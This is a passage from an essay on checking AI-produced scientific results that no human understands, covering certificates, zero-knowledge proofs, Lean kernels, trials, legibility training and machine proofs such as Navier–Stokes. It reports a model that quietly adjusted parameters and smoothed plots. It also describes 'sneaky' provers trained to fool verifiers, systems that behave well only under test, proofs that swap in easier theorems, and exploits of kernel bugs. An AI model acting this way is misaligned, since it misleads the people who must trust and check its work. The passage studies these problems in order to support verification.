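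For that, the experts need to understand the tests, which is easier than understanding the membrane. But the tests cover only what somebody thought of testing. An engineer who could read the design might notice that the membrane would shed fibres into the water, or that a small change would turn the filter into a way of concentrating poisons. If nobody can ever read the design, people will learn of such dangers only by testing for them, by accident, or from the device.

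Finally, people have to judge when to trust the device. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes supervising the language model Claude Opus 4.5 through a difficult particle physics calculation in December 2025. The work took two weeks, and he estimates that he and a graduate student would have needed one to two years. An early draft looked professional, and its plots matched his expectations. Then he found that the model had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree. It had also left one source of uncertainty out of a later plot and smoothed the curve. The paper's central formula was wrong too, because the model had copied part of it from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that mistake. He had two other models check the calculations, but in a few places all three missed some terms.

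Schwartz caught these errors because he had deliberately chosen a problem he could have solved himself. In 2022 he had looked forward to AI research beyond his own "cognitive horizon", and nobody could check that kind of research in the same way. Such research might still be useful. If a spaceship flies, its flight is good evidence for its design, whoever or whatever produced it. A long calculation that no experiment can test has no such evidence, unless it can be checked mechanically.

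Claim B is therefore too strong. Deutsch's oracle needs users who can explain things because it only predicts, but a device that also designs and repairs needs users who know what they want and can independently check what they get.

### Four kinds of value

Deutsch doesn't think usefulness is the main point of a theory. He writes that calling prediction the purpose of a theory is like saying the purpose of a spaceship is to burn fuel. Results have at least four kinds of value, and some depend much more on understanding than others.

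Practical benefit depends less on understanding than other kinds of usefulness do. A filter cleans a town's water just as well if nobody understands how it works, although people are then less able to foresee when it will fail.

Knowing that something is true can also be valuable, even if it has no practical use. Many people would like to know whether there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa, and would be glad of a reliable answer from a device even if they could never learn how the device produced it. But they have to understand the question. If a theory used concepts that humans could not understand, people might have good evidence that its text was true without knowing what it claimed, and that would be worth very little to them.

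A result that no human can ever understand can't give us understanding, which Heidari and Mohseni consider valuable beyond the knowledge it brings. Many mathematicians think that proofs exist mainly to provide it. As consolation, Schwartz suggests that we can admire machines for understanding what we can't, as we admire athletes and artists. But someone watching a high jump can see the bar and knows what it would take to clear it, while people who admired an incomprehensible theory would admire only its effects.

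The fourth kind is fruitfulness, or how much a result helps later work. *The Industrialization of Research* says that when scientists can read a theory, they can find its errors, form new hypotheses by analogy with it, explain it to non-specialists and connect it with other disciplines. Without understanding, they lose most of this. They can still build on the result as a finished part, as a brewery might depend on the town's filter, and AI systems might develop the ideas behind it. But the paper warns that people could then come to depend on AI both to produce theories and to explain them, with no obvious way out.

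People understood Newton's law of gravity and could reason with it, even though Newton couldn't explain why masses attract each other. They lacked a deeper explanation, which is a much smaller gap than not understanding the law itself. So the law's great usefulness doesn't show that a result no one can ever understand would be useful.

If a result is not yet understood, the last two kinds of value are only delayed. Patients already benefit from lithium, and if somebody works out how it affects mood, scientists will gain an explanation that may suggest better drugs. People never get these later benefits from a result that no human can ever understand.

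### Whether people could still direct and correct science

Heidari and Mohseni argue that science needs human understanding for more than its own sake, because without it the scientific community could no longer direct or correct science. They assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate and efficient than human researchers, so their case doesn't depend on the errors AI makes today. They think researchers should delegate a task to AI only if the community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. They also think accountable humans should continue to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for people.

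Understanding is not enough to give a community control. *The Industrialization of Research* criticises the Genesis Mission, a large American programme for AI-driven science, for leaving out climate research. Climate scientists understand what is missing, but they don't set the programme's priorities.

It is not always necessary either, since the town can choose its filter by results. The difficulty is greater in basic research. People can ask for clean water or longer lives because they already have those ideas, but nobody in 1850 could have asked for a laser. That idea came from a theory that physicists understood well enough to see what it made possible. If people could never understand new theories, they could only direct research towards goals they could already describe or accept the device's suggestions. Heidari and Mohseni want people to endorse such proposals for reasons they can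 state, but here their only reason might be that earlier suggestions had turned out well.

Correcting a mistake can also require less understanding than the claim suggests. If people fell ill after the town installed the filter, the town could go back to the old one. It would need good records, a working alternative and the authority to switch, but not a theory of how the membrane works. If the filter caused a slow, unfamiliar illness, though, doctors might not connect it with the water unless they had some idea of how the filter could do harm.

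The town could ask the device to look for such harms, but that might not help if the device itself was at fault. Heidari and Mohseni point out that a system's accuracy so far doesn't guarantee that it will stay accurate in new domains or that it pursues human ends. Confirming either requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems in question, and they argue that for now this means humans who understand. They concede that this reason for human understanding would be weaker if someone found a way to make AI systems pursue human ends and could verify that it worked.

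Heidari and Mohseni also answer the objection that science loses understanding all the time. For example, few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the past, this understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists. AI systems can take over the whole process, including the criticism through which people would otherwise find mistakes.

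This is a good argument against letting human understanding disappear from science as a whole. It is a much weaker argument against using particular results that nobody understands, because a community that understands its goals, its tests and most of its other knowledge can still do a lot to direct and correct how such results are used. Heidari and Mohseni would label these results as verified but not understood, and require any paper that relied on one to say so. In emergencies they would let researchers skip the work of understanding, if the stakes were exceptional, the decision was democratic and public, and the results had priority for later study.

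Demanding understanding too early can also delay the acceptance of valuable results. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) finds that current AI systems still depend on people to formulate problems and evaluate results, but he warns that future discoveries might look implausible or even hallucinatory to the scientists assessing them. He mentions Mendel's laws of inheritance as a discovery that came too early for its audience. Biologists largely ignored them for more than thirty years, although Mendel's reasoning was not beyond them. A community that accepted only what it already understood might reject a valuable result for much longer.

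People could still use a result that no one could ever understand, but it would always be labeled "not understood". It would be prudent to watch for a wide range of harms, keep older methods working and limit how much else depends on it.

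## How to check what nobody understands

People who rely on a result they can't understand need some other reason to trust it. Ideally the reason comes with the result and is easy to test, however hard the result was to find.

### Certificates

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether 1,000,000,016,000,000,063 is a prime number. The system answers that it isn't, because

1,000,000,007 × 1,000,000,009 = 1,000,000,016,000,000,063.

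A patient child can confirm this with one multiplication. Finding the factors by trying every odd number from 3 upwards would take about 500 million divisions, or about 950 years at one a minute, day and night. The two factors are a *certificate*, evidence supplied with an answer that makes the answer easy to check. The check is the same whether the system found them by a method nobody could follow or by a lucky guess.

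Some answers have no obvious certificate. A route through fifty cities that is shorter than 5,000 kilometres is its own certificate, because anyone can add up the distances. But if no such route exists, nobody knows a general way to show this with evidence that is always short and easy to check. Similarly, checking that a design works is often easier than checking that no better design is possible.

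People can check some other claims by random tests. Suppose a system multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the product is C. Repeating the work by the usual method would take a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column r of a thousand zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes at most 3 million. The two always agree if C is right, and they disagree at least half the time if any number in C is wrong. A wrong C therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty tests, each with a new r. The checker has to keep each r secret until the system has submitted C, because a system that knew r in advance could choose a wrong C that passes.

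Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, mention this test, due to Freivalds, and a more everyday one. To find out whether a conference schedule has any clashes, an organiser checks one of its J requirements at random. If the schedule has a clash, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J. This guarantee is real but weak. With 1,000 requirements and a single clash, a random check misses it 999 times in 1,000, so the organiser might as well check them all. Freivalds's test does better because a single wrong number in C makes half of all possible comparisons fail.

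Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that when work depends on many human judgements, a person can check a few of them and trust the outcome if it would stay the same even with a small fraction of the judgements wrong. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the outcome depends on each of a long series of unpredictable judgements, the checker has to look at all of them. A similar case is a long contract in which one bad clause could ruin the client.

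### Evidence without any explanation

In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the checker learns only that the claim is true, whereas someone who checks a factorization by multiplying two factors also sees the factors.

Take a network of dots in which 100 lines each join two dots. The claim is that one can colour every dot red, green or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. An AI system has found such a colouring, and its owners want to convince a sceptic without revealing it. They can do this by repeating four steps:

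1. The system swaps the three colours at random, so that all the red dots might become blue and all the blue ones red.
2. It covers every dot, in practice with a cryptographic lock that prevents it from changing the colour later.
3. The checker picks a line at random.
4. The system uncovers the dots at the two ends, and the checker confirms that their colours differ.

If no valid colouring exists, then whatever the system puts under the covers, at least one of the 100 lines is faulty. A cheat therefore survives each round with a probability of at most 0.99, and survives 2,000 rounds with a probability of at most

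0.99^2000 ≈ 0.0000000019,

or about 2 in a billion.

In each round, the checker sees only two different colours, chosen at random. She could have produced the same record herself by rolling dice. The system swaps the colours again every round, so she can't combine what she saw in different rounds. She ends up almost certain that a colouring exists but learns nothing about why.

This method lets people check a claim without understanding why it is true, and it works for more than colouring. Computer scientists can convert the claim that a theorem has a formal proof of under a million lines into a colouring problem, although the network would be vastly larger and the check would take many more rounds. In principle, people could become almost certain that a theorem has a proof without seeing a line of it.

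But they would need a machine to do the checking. Suppose the checker misreads one pair of colours in a hundred as matching, and rejects the claim at the first failure. An honest system would then have about a 2 in a billion chance of surviving 2,000 rounds, no better than the cheat's. Zhang and colleagues include such mistakes in their mathematics. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives the reviewer another chance to reject a true one, so the best length for a review depends on how reliable and how tired the reviewer is.

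### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant such as Lean turns a long proof into something like a certificate that a program can check. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, then checks each step against a fixed list of rules. For example, if earlier lines establish that the square of every even number is even and that 6 is even, the kernel accepts that 6² is even, because the rules allow a statement about every even number to be applied to 6. It rejects any step the rules don't allow, even one that any mathematician would find obvious.

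In *Lean*, a set of notes from an MIT lecture, Subramanian (2026) explains that this design suits AI because only the kernel needs to be trustworthy. The programs that search for proofs can be as large and obscure as anyone likes, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues see proof assistants as a response to human proofs too, since these have become so sophisticated that they strain human comprehension.

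Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.) According to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a second bug in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers issued a fix an hour after his report.

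One safeguard is to use several independently written kernels. Lean (2026) lists kernels in different programming languages and points out that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. One of them, nanoda, did not have the second July bug, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Kumar had demonstrated this with a nanoda bug that its developers had only just fixed. Independent kernels seldom have the same accidental bug, but someone who wants to cheat can look for a different bug in each.

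The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classifies AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious. In its strictest procedure, a person first writes the theorem in a trusted file. A separate tool then processes the AI system's proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that theorem, and can run it through more than one kernel. People must still trust that Lean's logic is consistent, that the isolation works, that no bug affects every kernel at once, and that the person wrote the right theorem.

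The July bugs are a good reason to use several kernels, but they don't give much reason to doubt mechanical checking in general. Experts can read and repair a kernel, even if they can't do the same with the proofs it checks. Stating the right theorem is a more lasting problem, because no kernel can help with it.

### Knowing what a proof proves

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl says that if a stranger mailed her a proof, she might need hours to work through it. If the stranger had written it for a proof assistant, she would only have to understand the technical terms in the statement of the theorem.

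Even that can be difficult. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might write this for a proof assistant as:

For every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2.

An AI system could prove this at once by using any prime larger than N as both p and q. The kernel would be right to accept the proof, because the statement doesn't require p and q to be different.

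Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, also warns that language models sometimes replace the original problem with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) mentions inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof is valid but worthless. He thought such tricks had been rare so far. He is also wary of proofs that add their own axioms, and reckons that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but a person has to decide whether to believe them.

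People still have to read the statement and all the definitions it depends on, and compare the statement with any readable version. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* notes that OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside its conventional one, and a person has to judge whether the two prove the same theorem.

People don't have to understand definitions that occur only inside the proof. The short proof of Boolos's curious inference depends on the idea of an inductive set, but its conclusion doesn't mention inductive sets. An AI system's proof might depend on a concept no human could grasp and still end with a plain statement about whole numbers. This is probably the best defence of premise 4, that people could use and check some results no human could ever understand. It doesn't extend to theorems whose statements include such a concept, since nobody would know what the kernel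 had confirmed.

A checked proof may also leave people disappointed. *P ≠ NP* is, roughly, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, the difference that makes certificates so useful. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a blog post, asks whether anyone would be satisfied by a proof of *P ≠ NP* that Lean had verified but they couldn't understand. They would at least know that the conjecture was true, which nobody knows now.

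### Trials and track records

A proof assistant's kernel could check a proof that a water filter works in a mathematical model of water, but only tests can show whether the town's water behaves like the model.

Suppose engineers test 300 of the new filters and none fails. If each filter fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The engineers want to know how large p could be before a clean record became a fluke, and they take a fluke to be anything with a chance below 5 per cent. So they solve

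(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean tests, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 filter in 100 fails. The true rate may be much lower, but their tests don't show that.

The rule shows that rare disasters are hard to rule out by testing. If one filter in 100,000 poisons its users, 300 tests will miss the problem 99.7 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate that high, the engineers would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

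It also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred filters from one factory, all tested in one dry summer, might share a weakness that appears only in a flood, and more tests that summer would not reveal it.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence if a design was chosen because of it. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 designs, all of which fail 1 per cent of the time, and engineers test each design 300 times. About 49 of the designs will have perfect records by luck. The engineers should therefore choose one and test it again from the start.

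A result is often supposed to improve on something, so people need to compare the two rather than just count failures. If the town randomly assigns 500 houses to the old filter and 500 to the new one, it might find illness in 60 houses with the old filter and 30 with the new. If the filters were equally good, luck would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand such trials. Doctors test medicines in much the same way, whether or not they know how the medicines work.

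Checking a track record tests the source of a result instead of the result itself. If a system has designed 3,000 filters that worked, the town has some reason to trust its next design before anyone builds it. That reason is weaker if the next design is very different from the earlier ones, or if the system can detect tests and does well only during them.

### Sullivan and the link to the world

According to *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks scientists who use an opaque model should be concerned about *link uncertainty*, or how little evidence they have that what the model does inside corresponds to anything in its subject. She thinks people often worry about the wrong kind of opacity instead. For example, a computer can work out the factorial of 5 by multiplying 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 in turn, or by working out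 the factorial of 4 and multiplying that by 5. Scientists who need the answer, 120, have no reason to care which method the computer uses.

Suppose a neural network recognises pneumonia in chest X-rays and is right 95 per cent of the time at one hospital. It may be responding to shadows in the lungs, or to a mark left by the portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients. Either would explain its accuracy, but only the shadows are caused by pneumonia. Studying all the network's weights might not settle which it is using. It would be more useful to cover the mark and see whether the diagnoses change, or to try the network at a hospital with different scanners.

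This advice makes checking much easier, because people can gather evidence about the link without following the whole computation. It works less well if the network depends on a concept no human could grasp. People would then have little idea where the link might break, so they would have to test it in many more places.

Kaiser and colleagues suggest leaving the machine opaque and asking it for theories instead of predictions. People can judge a scientist's theory without knowing what went on in the scientist's head, and they could judge a machine's theory the same way. That seems right if people already have the theory's concepts or can build them from concepts they have. Otherwise, they could test only the theory's predictions.

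### Results that resist checking

Some results have no certificate and allow few useful tests.

Advice can be hard to check if its effects are slow or irreversible. An AI system might recommend a site for storing nuclear waste for 10,000 years, or a way of cooling the planet. Nobody could undo a change to the whole climate the way the town can go back to its old filter. A single success would also prove little. With n = 1, the equation above gives p = 0.95, so a method that worked once might still fail 95 per cent of the time. People can sometimes follow the advice in small, reversible steps or try it on a small scale, but a small trial won't reveal effects that appear only on a large scale.

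A theory may have few consequences that anyone can test. For example, a new theory of gravity might agree with the old one everywhere except inside black holes. Physicists who understood it could at least judge whether it was simpler than its rivals and how well it fitted with the rest of physics. If nobody understood it, they would have only its agreement with known data, which many false theories would share.

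Texts are also difficult to check because their author may be trying to persuade the reader, which isn't a problem when an engineer checks a water filter. Zhang and colleagues report a study of fact-checking in which explanations from a language model made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In another study they cite, a single adviser argued for an answer while a less informed judge asked questions. Many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

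Dividing an argument into small steps doesn't reliably let people check it. In experiments where each judge saw only one step, the judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps and their combined verdict was unreliable. Having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues point out that this method assumes the systems are equally able and one of them is truthful. A dishonest system may also construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

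Zhang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule. The checker can ask as many questions as she likes, but she can count a test as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing it. This keeps her from being swayed by eloquence, but she also can't accept the many claims for which nobody has such a test, including most advice about politics or how to live.

### Training AI systems to write checkable solutions

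AI systems can write solutions in many ways, so researchers have tried training them to choose ways that a weaker checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model without this aim, rewarding it only for right answers to school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

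The researchers then set up a game between a large model and a small one. The small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model played two roles, and in both it earned rewards for solutions that convinced the small model. These solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained the small model on solutions that included the latest sneaky ones.

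Over several rounds the small model became harder to fool, and people found the helpful solutions easier to judge, although nobody had trained the large model on human judgements. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to see through, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Their method reduced accuracy, a loss they call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model trained to be checkable solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the one trained only to be correct.

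Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem by any method, and the other, a translator, rewrites the solution for the checker while keeping the same answer. On their test problems the solver scored 57.0 per cent and the translator 56.9, while a single model trained in roughly the older way scored 22.3. But they used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

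A translator of this kind preserves the answer but not necessarily the reasoning. That may be enough for checking, since any valid proof of the answer will do. The translator is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the solver found the answer. It can't work for an answer that has no proof the checker can follow.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training makes models less helpful to weaker ones. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave weaker models longer and longer opening portions of each piece and recorded how often those models reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh of the twelve for helpfulness, but two others with high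 accuracy ranked first and third. The study leaves out leading commercial models, which show users only summaries of their reasoning.

The latest results on question-and-answer checking are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues had one language model question another about difficult science problems. For some pairs of models, but not others, answers that the second model defended without revising were more accurate than the rest. *Trust but Verify* (2026) attributes the strong results in physics and chemistry to the questioner knowing enough to keep challenging the other model over many rounds.

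None of these experiments asked people to check a solution they could never have understood. Kirchner's participants judged school mathematics under time pressure, and the training relied on problems with known answers. His team found that the game became unstable when the small model had only about a ten-thousandth of the large one's computing power. They could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspected that a checker can be too weak for the task. If AI systems ever get that far ahead of people, clearer writing may not be enough, and people would have to depend on certificates, kernels and trials.

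## Proofs that people cannot follow

Mathematicians have had to trust computers for the proof of a famous theorem since 1976. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. People had been trying to prove this since 1852. Appel and Haken's proof relied partly on a computer, which spent more than a thousand hours on cases that nobody could have worked through by hand.

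### Four colours

The plan of their proof is easier to follow than its reputation suggests. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest regions. Mathematicians can assume that exactly three regions meet at every corner. Euler's formula then implies that the neighbour counts of all F regions, including everything outside the map as one region, add up to 6F − 12. The average is below six, so at least one region has five neighbours or fewer.

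In the smallest map that needs five colours, no region can have three or fewer neighbours. If one did, shrinking it to nothing would leave a smaller map that four colours could fill. When the region was put back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving the fourth free for it, so the map would not need five.

A region with four neighbours is harder to colour if the neighbours are, in order around it, red, green, blue and yellow. We start at the red neighbour and mark every region we can reach by crossing only red and blue regions. If the blue neighbour isn't marked, we swap red and blue in all the marked regions. The red neighbour turns blue, which frees red for the region in the middle. If the blue neighbour is marked, the marked regions separate the green neighbour from the yellow one, so the same method must work with green and yellow.

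Alfred Kempe published this argument in 1879, together with a similar one for five neighbours. Mathematicians accepted both for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the second. Appel and Haken replaced the faulty argument with a list of more than 1,800 arrangements of several regions. They showed, largely by hand, that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list. They then used the computer to show, one arrangement at a time, that such a map couldn't contain any of them, with more elaborate versions of the argument for four neighbours.

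The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer proof of the four-color theorem changes the idea of a proof. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could go through all of it. Nobody had gone through the computer's part or ever would. People accepted it because they believed the machine had worked properly. That is a belief about the physical world, like trusting a telescope, so Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now relied partly on experiment.

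Tymoczko compared appealing to a computer with appealing to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought the two appeals have the same form, and that the appeal to the computer is better justified only because people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking a proof and was never part of what makes something a proof. If he is right, mathematicians have found a new way to check proofs but haven't changed what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that proofs had always relied partly on experience. Anyone who does a long calculation on paper relies on having copied and remembered the figures correctly.

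The history of the theorem supports these replies. Kempe's argument was short and anyone could survey it, yet it was wrong. In 1981, while writing a master's thesis, Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40 per cent of the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand and found a significant error, which they later repaired. Tymoczko was right that people's confidence in the proof depended partly on facts about machines, but the human checking had been less reliable than the computer's. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in Coq, a proof assistant, which left people with much less to take on trust.

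People may understand a proof even if no one can read through it in full. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a new proof of the four colour theorem, on the same plan as the earlier one but with only 633 arrangements. They could not have rebuilt the argument without understanding it. People still have 633 separate reasons why four colours are enough, rather than a single one.

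### A proof of 200 terabytes

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a far longer proof about a question that is even simpler to state. Three whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. In the 1980s Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

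The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, and anyone can confirm this by checking a list of their colours. Adding 7,825 makes such a colouring impossible. It is the longest side of seven triples, including (625, 7,800, 7,825) and (5,180, 5,865, 7,825). In every successful colouring of the smaller numbers, at least one of the seven has two red shorter sides and at least one other has two blue ones, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue.

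To prove this, a computer had to rule out 2^7825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. It split the problem into about a million cases. In each case, it fixed the colours of some numbers and worked out what colours other numbers had to be. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 must be red, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. The computer ruled out a case when it found that some number would have to be both colours.

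The calculation took 800 processors about two days. Its full record filled 200 terabytes, and reading it at a page a minute would take about 11,000 people their whole careers. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later confirmed the result with a checking program that they had proved correct in Coq.

Every step in those 200 terabytes uses only the ideas in this example. Nobody knows why the limit is 7,825, and there may be no reason. Each new triple adds a restriction, and perhaps the restrictions accumulate until no colouring is left. In that case the exact limit is an accident, and there is little to understand about it.

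There could still be an explanation for why *some* limit exists. A proof that worked for any number of colours might show why triples of a single colour are unavoidable, though it would probably give a limit far above 7,825. Nobody would find such a proof by reading the 200 terabytes, which record only that each case fails.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

People designed the methods of both those proofs and left the cases to machines. In September 2026 machines found the method as well.

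The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. To win, a solver must prove any one of four statements in the official problem description. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while under C and D, a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it.

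According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Clay problems. It assigned A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. When some agents settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved more effort to Navier–Stokes and gave the agents that solution to work from. It also passed useful insights between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached a proof of C and D on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean. OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript and the Lean files on 8 September.

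On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone, though it said only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". As of 20 September, Gamburd could find no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the files, examined their axioms and confirmed that they state what Clay asks for.

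Two days later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quoted Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, as saying that the files compiled and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. His comments cover part of what Gamburd was looking for, but not the comparison with Clay's wording.

Few of the mathematicians who talked to NPR had learned anything from the manuscript. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper", but he was hardly neutral. He and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem, and he was in dispute with OpenAI over how it had treated them. Gómez-Serrano said the manuscript didn't make clear which parts were important, which were routine or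 how one idea led to the next. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

These are complaints about writing. None of the three suggested that the proof used ideas people could not acquire.

### What the Lean files confirm

The manuscript and the Lean files also contained different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a small example of how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted this proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

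They then found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's work. One lemma solves an equation for an unknown function and limits the size of the solution's first m derivatives, using the derivatives of the function it came from. In the manuscript, m + 4 derivatives are enough, while the closest theorem in the Lean files uses m + 5.

The manuscript's reason is short. A function with m + 4 derivatives under control consists of waves whose sizes shrink at least as fast as n^−(m+4), where n is the frequency. Solving the equation costs one power of n and taking m derivatives costs m more, which leaves n^−3. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near n is roughly proportional to n, so the total behaves like the sum of

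n · n^−3 = 1/n²,

which is finite. This seems right, but the Lean theorem doesn't confirm it, because it follows a slightly more wasteful route to a weaker conclusion. In another place, the manuscript and the Lean files limit the same pressure term by different expressions, reached by different arguments, and neither limit is easy to compare with the other.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the manuscript is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean files contain a solution, but a different one from the manuscript's. OpenAI answered that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

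If so, the theorem is as secure as before, but the version that Lean has checked is the hardest to read. People who want to understand the theorem will therefore study the manuscript, whose individual steps Lean has not checked. They could learn a false lemma from it even though the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is in general harder than any problem a computer could solve, because someone has to resolve its ambiguities. Their result is about translating every possible text, but mathematicians regularly resolve the ambiguities of particular papers, often by considering what the author must have meant. The result therefore gives no reason to doubt that someone could compare this manuscript with its Lean files line by line.

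### How people came to follow it

According to a report in late October, the mathematician Scott Armstrong thought that specialists had by then largely grasped the proof's ideas. Better evidence comes from Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University who rewrote the proof for human readers. They published *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* in September 2026. *Part II* followed in November and completed what they call a "readable and accessible account" of OpenAI's work. In it they say that none of the mathematics was originally theirs.

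The proof describes a vortex that shrinks towards a point. Let λ be its width. Its length is about λ^(1−δ), where δ is a positive number smaller than 1/200, so it gets thinner in proportion as it shrinks. The fluid in it moves at a speed of about λ^−(1+δ), which grows without limit. The energy doesn't, because energy depends on the volume times the square of the speed, which is about

λ² · λ^(1−δ) · λ^−(2+2δ) = λ^(1−3δ),

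and this falls to zero along with λ.

Such a vortex can't satisfy the equations on its own, because it needs a supply of momentum that becomes infinite as it collapses. The rules allow only a smooth outside force, which can't supply that. The proof gets the momentum from the fluid itself, by adding small, fast ripples that Lei and Ren call pulses. The velocity in a ripple averages to zero, as cos x does, but the momentum that a moving fluid carries depends on products of velocities, and cos² x averages ½. Ripples can therefore carry momentum steadily in one direction. If they move at about λ^−(1+δ/2), they carry momentum at a rate of about the square of that, λ^−(2+δ), which is the amount the vortex lacks.

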